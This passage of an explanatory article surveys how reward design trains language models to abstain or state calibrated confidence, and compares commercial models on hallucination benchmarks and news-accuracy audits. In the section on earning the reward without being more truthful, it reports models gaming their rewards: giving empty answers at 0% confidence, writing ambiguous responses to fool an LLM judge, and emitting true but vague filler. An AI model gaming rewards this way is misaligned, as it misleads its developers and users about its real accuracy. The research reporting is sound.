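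Slightly lowering the reward for abstention doesn't remove this push. GRPO usually divides the differences in reward by their spread, so an abstention with a reward of −0.9 gets the same boost in such a group as one with a reward of 0.

### Rewarding abstention only on questions the model can't solve

*KARL* bases the reward on whether the model currently seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the model's eight responses is right, correct answers get 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. The estimate of what the model can answer changes as it learns.

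Training runs in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the ordinary binary reward, so that the model keeps practising, and the other half use the new reward, so that it retains the ability to abstain. In the second, all the questions use the new reward. When the whole first stage used the binary reward, the model completely stopped abstaining and the second stage couldn't restore abstention, as Bottman and Oblomkov's formula predicts.

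The table gives the percentages of right, abstaining and wrong responses on Natural Questions for two small models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| *KARL*'s method | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

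The method removed many errors without reducing accuracy below that of the untrained models. Its accuracy was lower than the binary reward's, by 13.6 points in Llama and 10.7 in Qwen. With the plain ternary reward, Qwen lost about half of the right answers it had given before training.

Part of the method's advantage over the ternary reward comes from a lower threshold. A question with only a 10% chance of success will get at least one right answer in eight attempts 57% of the time, and abstaining then loses a point. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, abstaining and answering have the same expected reward when

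$$(1-p)^7 = p$$

which gives a *p* of about 20%. The method therefore encourages some answers that are much more likely to be wrong than right.

The best method depends on the penalty for an error. For Llama, *KARL*'s method scores highest of the four when the penalty is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the plain ternary reward does better above that. For Qwen, the ternary reward already scores higher at a penalty of 1, with a net score of 6.8 against 2.1. *KARL* still ranks its own method first for both models because it uses a different measure, which gives little credit to a model that abstains on most questions.

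The method also depends on the difficulty of the training questions. Llama trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. During training, it had rarely met a question where abstaining would earn a reward.

### Choosing what an abstention is worth

The ternary reward risks collapse but does not always cause it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on CRAG, a factual benchmark, and provided retrieved documents with each question. The model still answered most questions. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A binary reward gave 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points relative to the binary one and roughly halved the errors.

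The loss in accuracy was larger when the model had to answer from memory. Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, and its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. The binary reward would have raised its correct answers to 35.3%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is *r*, and right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, the threshold for answering is (1 + *r*)/2. They report the net score and the shares of wrong answers and abstentions for Llama with documents, from which the other columns follow:

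| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best. This isn't surprising, because they judged the models by net score, which, like the neutral reward, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. If an error instead subtracts 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, as the threshold rule predicts.

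Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried much harsher penalties for wrong answers. They trained a separate version of Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics for each penalty, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. With no penalty, the model got about 89% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. At a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right.

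On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. When trained with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

### Paying the same for "I don't know" as for a right answer

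Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a reward with only two values, but they draw the line in a different place. Another language model compares each response with retrieved web documents, and

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{if it finds one}\end{cases}$$

They call this Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, as a correct answer does.

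Taken alone, this reward would favour abstaining on every question, since an abstention always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it is right. A second part of the training objective prevents this by charging the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best response to both parts is to give each response *y* a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

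where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Right answers and abstentions get the same boost, so their ratio stays as it was, and with a small β the wrong answers almost vanish. Suppose the original model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, a wrong one 60% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. It should end up right 75% of the time and abstain 25% of the time. On an obscure question where it started with 1% right, 94% wrong and 5% abstentions, it should abstain 83% of the time.

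A real model can't adjust its behavior on each question separately, and on new questions it has to rely on whatever signs of its own ignorance it has learned to use. Still, the results moved in the predicted direction. After training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy would have stayed at about 22%.

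The model answered about 18% of all PopQA questions correctly, down from about 20%. On GPQA, correct answers fell from about 49% to 44%, and wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The model had not lost the ability to answer, since it did slightly better than before on both tests when the prompt told it to guess (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA).

But at 40.2% accuracy, most of the answers Qwen attempted on PopQA were still wrong. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it would score −8.8, lower than a model that abstained on every question. The training made Qwen much more cautious, but not enough for a user who minds errors even moderately.

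### Scoring a stated probability

An abstention shows only that a model's confidence was below some threshold. A stated probability gives more information, provided that training rewards the model for reporting its actual confidence.

A **proper scoring rule** gives people the best expected score when they state their true probability. One of the best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a journal for weather forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

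$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. Someone with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.21 on average by saying 70%, 0.30 by saying 100%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

Squaring the difference between *c* and *y* removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.42 by stating 70% confidence and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

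Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned the Brier score into a training reward. The model reasons about a question, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and states its confidence. It then earns

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of 0.96 for a right answer stated with 80% confidence and −0.64 for a wrong answer stated with the same confidence.

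A model that states its true probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The combined reward therefore gives it no incentive to improve its calibration by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

### How the confidence reward averages over every threshold

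The RLCR reward is an average of ternary rewards. For a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and an abstention 0. This is the usual scoring, in which a wrong answer gets a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), with every value multiplied by 1 − *t*. Suppose the model states a confidence *c*, and a simple program gives the model's answer if *c* is above *t* and abstains otherwise.

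Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each equally likely. The program answers only when *t* is below *c*, so the averages are

$$\text{right: } \int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = c - \frac{c^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^c (-t)\,dt = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

RLCR gives a reward of 1 − (1 − *c*)² = 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the model's stated confidence. Both are exactly twice the average reward the model would get across all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1 if it answered only when *c* was above *t*, and got 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so RLCR trains a model for every threshold at once.

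Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the reward this way after a more direct approach failed. They had first picked a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model abstained about as often whatever the stated threshold, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar result when they stated penalties of 0 to 10 in the prompt. Their single model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the models they had trained separately.

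The choice of scoring rule determines which users' penalties matter most. The derivation weights all thresholds equally, which puts half the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9. A hospital that needs 99% certainty is concerned with a range that gets very little weight. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a version with more weight near 0 and 1, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

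### What confidence training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence. They trained other models on mathematics. The table compares the ordinary binary reward with RLCR. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.5 again means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones:

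| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy: binary, RLCR | Calibration error: binary, RLCR | AUROC: binary, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| HotpotQA → six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Mathematics → five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |

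RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on. The binary model stated 90–100% confidence for almost every answer, so its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Telling the binary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. A separate classifier of the same size, trained to judge the binary model's answers, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but using it means running a second model, and it was worse at ranking answers on unfamiliar subjects.

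The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3 8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23. RLCR brought confidence closer to accuracy on average, but users also need confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and RLCR's scores do so only moderately well. An AUROC of 0.69 is close to the 0.71 of the model that Yona and colleagues simulated, which had to withhold about half its right answers to get its errors down to 5%.

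Several papers from 2026 try to improve the training signal. One difficulty with RLCR is that each answer is either right or wrong, so a model can learn that it has a 60% chance of being right only from many noisy results. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the model's stated confidence with the success rate of a group of responses to the same question. If 5 of 8 are right, the target is 62.5%. Even the absolute difference between confidence and target then works as a measure, because the model no longer gains by exaggerating its confidence.

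A model also has to try a confidence level before training can reinforce it, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time but only ever states 95% or 99% confidence. The reward can favour 95% over 99%, but nothing directly teaches the model to say 30%. A similar problem arises when a model has stopped abstaining, because training then has no abstentions to reinforce.

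*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models that reason about several possible answers instead of committing to one. Such a model could offer both answers when a question has two plausible ones.

### Ways to earn the reward without being more truthful

Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit gaps between the reward and what developers want. With confidence rewards, the biggest gap appears when there is no separate reward for correct answers. Damani and colleagues trained one model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which counts as perfect calibration because the answers were wrong.

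Adding a reward for correctness doesn't close the gap for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score charges −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so a confident error can cost any amount. With 1 point for being right, a model that states its true confidence earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative unless *p* is above about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, and so beats an honest attempt at anything harder. In a toy task where the model had to predict random draws, the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, while the Brier version got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version behaved normally and scored 59.5%. The loophole exists in theory for both tasks, but the model found it only in the one where it was nearly always unsure.

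A model can exploit a reward for abstention by writing ambiguous responses. *KARL* found that the model in training learned to do this when another language model judged each response as right, wrong or an abstention. The judge would count an ambiguous response as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for a wrong answer either way. *KARL* prevents this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know", counting every response that contains one as an abstention, and sending only the rest to the judge.

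That fix has its own drawback, which is that the rule counts some answers as abstentions even though they contain a clear prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a response states that a chicken population would probably increase after farmers had killed the hawks, then adds that it doesn't know the exact outcome. A reward that treats all doubt as abstention gives a model no incentive to make its doubtful answers informative.

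### Abstaining or answering with stated doubt

An answer like "probably 1912, but I'm only 40% sure" gives the reader a date to look up, which "I don't know" does not. If a model with a 50% threshold withholds ten answers that each have a 40% chance of being right, it withholds about four right ones. Training with the ternary reward had this effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whose share of right answers on Natural Questions fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

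When a model states its confidence, the same model can also serve users who need different levels of certainty, without further training. A quiz app can show every answer, while a hospital can hide answers with confidence below 95%. A reward for abstention fixes one threshold during training. A program can use stated confidence to decide when to abstain, as Moros-Daval's filter does, but if the model only says "I don't know", the user has to ask again to get an answer.

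Asking again sometimes gets a correct answer from a model that abstained. When a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on a logic puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the puzzle up to 64 times until it answered. The share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the share it got wrong also rose, from about 3% to about 7%.

They argue for training abstention directly mainly because it is easier, since a model that only has to decide whether an answer is worth giving at a known penalty doesn't need an accurate probability for every answer. Before it has an answer to rate, a model may also have to decide whether to keep working on a problem or give up. On competition mathematics, their specialised models matched an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty and beat it at every penalty they tried, especially the high ones.

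Damani and colleagues ran the reverse comparison. They trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. It matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The comparison is hardly fair, because the model had never been rewarded for stating a probability. Each method did best at the task it was trained for. A developer therefore has reason to prefer abstention when there is a single known penalty for wrong answers, and confidence when the model has many kinds of users.

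Stated doubt helps only if readers use it. In the *Nature* study of 32 models, participants often accepted wrong answers even when they knew a question was hard. A stated confidence level might help them more than their own sense of difficulty, but these training experiments didn't test that on people. For a stranger's birthday, "15 June, with 0.3% confidence" is worse than "I don't know", because the date carries almost no information and someone may copy it without the number. Stated doubt is most useful when an answer is uncertain but much better than a blind guess.

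### New subjects

*KARL*'s method transferred well to biomedical questions after training on Natural Questions. Llama's wrong answers on the biomedical questions fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its right answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. The plain ternary reward reduced wrong answers further, to 4.0%, but right answers fell to 39.0%.

Training with rewards seems to transfer better than training on examples of abstaining. Wei and colleagues compared their ternary reward with R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in repeated trials. After training on factual questions, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the ternary reward got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. R-Tuning probably transferred worse because it trained the model to imitate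 a phrase, whereas reward training scored that phrase relative to the model's own attempts to answer.

Calibration learned in one domain can carry over to another, even when the model has little knowledge of the second. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics alone, and its calibration error on SimpleQA matched those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have far more factual knowledge. The match is less impressive than it sounds because a small model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, so it can be well calibrated by giving nearly every answer a low confidence score.

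RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the subject changed, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. On subjects other than mathematics, one version trained on mathematics often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

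### Long answers

Most of these rewards treat a response as right, wrong or an abstention, which doesn't fit a biography with thirty claims. Binary RAR does apply to long answers, because a single contradiction reduces the reward to zero. After this training, Qwen3 8B mostly left out claims that would have been wrong. It made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

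A model can also exploit the reward by leaving things out. When Chen and colleagues weakened the part of the objective that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the responses became too short to be useful. A more finely graded reward, based on the share of claims that the documents supported, instead encouraged true but irrelevant statements and vague generalities. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with this reward, but only to 53.9 with Binary RAR.

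Binary RAR checks whether a response contradicts the retrieved documents, so a false claim that none of them mentions still earns the full reward. Binary RAR is therefore least reliable on obscure subjects, where documents are scarce and models fabricate the most.

Wu, Liu and colleagues keep the whole response and mark the doubtful parts, because replacing one step of a mathematical solution with "I don't know" would make the later steps meaningless. Their model states a confidence for each step, and the interface highlights steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained these confidences only on whether the final answer was right. On a set of hard competition problems, filtering by step still improved the ratio of right to wrong material more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's own confidences did. However, the gain was less than a quarter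 of what the small model achieved by withholding entire answers.

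## What models do when wrong answers cost points, and in everyday use

Most of the experiments with new training rewards used small open models. Developers of large commercial models rarely explain in detail how they trained them, so outsiders have to judge the models by test results. AA-Omniscience, a prominent test, has deducted a point for every wrong answer since November 2025. A year of its results is enough to check whether commercial models now guess less.

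Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court. They tested the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. A net score near zero therefore partly reflects the choice of questions, and the same model would do much better on the questions people usually ask.

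The models have to answer from memory, without a search engine. The prompt tells them to be clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This falls between an open and a closed rubric. The prompt makes clear that an error is worse than abstaining, but it doesn't state that the penalty is exactly one point, which would mean a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

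Another language model grades the answers, and its instructions are strict about detail. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as wrong, so some recorded hallucinations are only imprecise. The grader treats hedged answers more leniently. One sample response says the model doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". Ginet is right, but the response counts as unattempted and scores zero.

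### Three developers on the same questions

At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. By September 2026, the best models scored above 40. The table lists models from three developers on the original version of the test. Some figures, including all the shares of wrong answers, are approximations calculated from the others.

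| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 20% | 51% | 43 |
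| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |

The last three models have almost the same net score, but their developers reached it in different ways. Google's models changed their behaviour most. Argon got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave only about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 40. Its whole 29-point gain in net score came from abstaining instead of guessing. The change also reduced accuracy, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts at 5 points below that of Argon's immediate predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

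OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-5 despite a higher hallucination rate. The gain came entirely from answering more questions correctly. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, answered slightly more questions correctly still, and also guessed much less often when it lacked the answer.

Anthropic started with the most cautious models. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right at launch, but it beat GPT-5 on net score because its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was only 26%. A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, but its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5.1 still made fewer errors overall than Claude 4.1 Opus because it got far more questions right.

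Models can guess quite different amounts under the same one-point penalty for wrong answers. A developer can raise a model's net score by teaching it more facts, getting it to abstain more often, or both.

### Newer questions and other penalties

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models scored lower on the new version, so the results can't be compared directly with the older ones.

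Argon's accuracy was nearly the same on both versions (50% and 48%), but its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Most likely, many of Argon's errors on the old version came from flawed questions. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes few ordinary errors, so faulty answer keys can account for a large part of its total, whereas they make little difference to the total for a model that guesses freely.

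On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 comes second with 48. The published figures are enough to estimate how four leading models would do under other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
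|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.6 points, Carbon if it is between 0.6 and 4 points, and Argon if it is higher. Someone preparing for a pub quiz and someone checking drug doses should therefore choose different models, although Carbon ranks first for both in a table of net scores.

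The last column is a little unfair to the Claude models, because their prompts didn't mention the nine-point penalty for errors. They might have abstained more if the prompts had. But the four-model study by Kalai and colleagues suggests that they still wouldn't have abstained enough, since every model it tested scored below zero at that penalty without extra help.

These are the latest results for the models named here, but developers now release new ones within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon, released in November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' general ranking.

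### Size and guessing

On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models got more questions right but didn't have consistently higher or lower hallucination rates, so size predicted guessing less well than it did in the 2024 *Nature* study. According to their launch article, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at launch, and so had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2.

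arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, takes a stronger position. It compares two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 with 753 billion. DeepSeek had a hallucination rate of 94%, and GLM only 28%. The post concludes that training on huge amounts of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer.

Two models aren't enough to support that conclusion. They come from different companies, which used different training data and rewards, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The cleaner comparisons in the *Nature* study kept the model family the same and changed only the size or the tuning. If size forced models to guess, it would also be hard to explain how Google cut its models' hallucination rate from 88% to 15% without losing much accuracy.

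MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard. Jackson and colleagues list the rate as 1%. Even a model that knows almost nothing can have a rate this low if it abstains on nearly every question.

A high rate can also look worse than it is. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster Google model, had a rate of 91%. The rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so, as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warns, it doesn't mean that 91% of the model's answers were false.

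Jackson and colleagues suggest using small, cautious models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku with a search engine. Such a model can still be valuable because, when it recognizes that it doesn't know something, it can look it up.

### What a leaderboard pays for abstention

Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests have little effect as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. One widely followed ranking now counts both. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests into a single score out of 100, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight. The index doesn't use the net score, though. It splits the weight into 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations:

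$$\text{index points} = 10\cdot\text{accuracy} + 5\cdot(1-\text{hallucination rate})$$

Five points matter because the top models' scores are close together. Carbon took first place in October with a score of 59, a day after Claude Opus 5.5 had led with 58. Carbon's hallucination rate was 39 percentage points lower than that of Opus 5.5, which added almost two points to its index score. With the same rate as Opus 5.5, Carbon would probably have come second, even if guessing had given it a few extra right answers.

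Under this formula, a model's score can drop slightly when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and abstains on 100, which is close to Fable 5.1's results. It earns 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucinations, or 8.36 in total. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it had abstained on, it earns 6.90 points for accuracy. But its 220 errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right (310, down from 320), so its points for avoiding hallucinations fall to 1.45 and its total to 8.35.

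The drop is too small to influence anyone, and it occurs only when a model is very accurate and prone to guessing. But it shows why the net score is a better basis for rewards, because the net score always rises by the same amount when a right answer replaces an abstention.

The other 85% of the index comes from tests that give no separate credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, still gives credit only for right answers. Some newer tests penalize fabrication more heavily. In the current version of a legal benchmark built with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the benefit of inventing a precedent to complete a memo, but it doesn't reward leaving a gap and saying so.

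The Decision Index, a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, comes closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. It reuses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam but adds an option to decline, so a model no longer has to guess when none of the answers seems likely enough.

### Did the scoring change the models?

The timing fits only loosely with the idea that penalties changed behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro must have been nearly finished when the test began in November 2025, so its 88% rate isn't evidence of how Google responded. Argon came out ten months later, which would have given Google enough time to respond.

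But other developers had about as much time to respond to the new test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both released in 2026, had hallucination rates of 86% and 94%. If the test put strong pressure on all developers, that pressure took effect slowly and unevenly.

Some models also guessed little before any such test existed. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best rate among leading models on the day the test appeared, and Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024. In November 2023, Anthropic advertised Claude 2.1 as making half as many false statements as its predecessor and being more willing to say it was unsure. So a developer can decide to train for abstention even when no prominent leaderboard rewards it.

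Developers that publish a net score don't consistently have models that guess less. Anthropic reported one in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, as Kalai and colleagues noted, but its most accurate later model, Fable 5.1, guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. As of spring 2026, Google published accuracy results but no hallucination rates for its latest models, but its models improved the most afterward.

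Several changes to Argon could have produced the same result on this test. Google may have rewarded abstention in training, given the model better information about which of its answers are doubtful, or made it better at following instructions, since the prompt asks models to admit when they don't know. Running Gemini 3 Pro and Argon on the same questions without the sentence about wrong answers would help separate the last explanation from the others. If the gap between them nearly disappeared, Argon would have learned to be careful on request, and people who ask it ordinary questions would benefit much less.

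Even at its strongest, this evidence would concern only Google. The results are good evidence that a developer can cut guessing sharply with a modest loss of accuracy, but weak evidence that scoring makes developers do so.

### Chatbots with search and long conversations

Everyday chatbot use is quite unlike a memory test. Chatbots usually search the web, users ask follow-up questions, and few users say that a wrong answer is worse than none.

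NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. It picks ten false claims that are circulating and puts each to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it compared two audits:

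| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

The title describes only the middle row. Correct responses also rose, because the chatbots stopped leaving questions unanswered. Of the 31 percentage points that had been non-answers, 14 became corrections and 17 became repeated falsehoods. With a penalty of 1 point for each repeated falsehood, the net score fell only slightly, from 33 to 30. The newer chatbots did better if the penalty is below about 0.8 of a point and worse if it is higher, as it surely should be for a false story about an election or a vaccine.

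This resembles the shift in the *Nature* study, where avoidance fell and both right and wrong answers increased, but the cause is different. NewsGuard attributes much of the change to web search. Chatbots used to decline questions about recent events because their training data ended too early. Once they could search, they answered every question, drawing in part on material that propaganda sites had published for chatbots to find. A chatbot that repeats a false story from such a site isn't guessing from memory, so penalizing wrong answers to questions that test memory may do little to prevent this.

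The non-answers of 2024 weren't all abstentions, either. A third of the prompts imitated someone trying to spread falsehoods, and a chatbot may decline those to prevent harm. NewsGuard also used different claims in the two years, and they may have differed in difficulty. But the fall from 31% to zero is too large for either point to fully explain.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found the same readiness to answer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union assessed about 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses, most often with the sources. The problems ranged from missing sources to false statements, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. The assistants declined to answer only about one question in 200, and with this record they should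 have declined more often.

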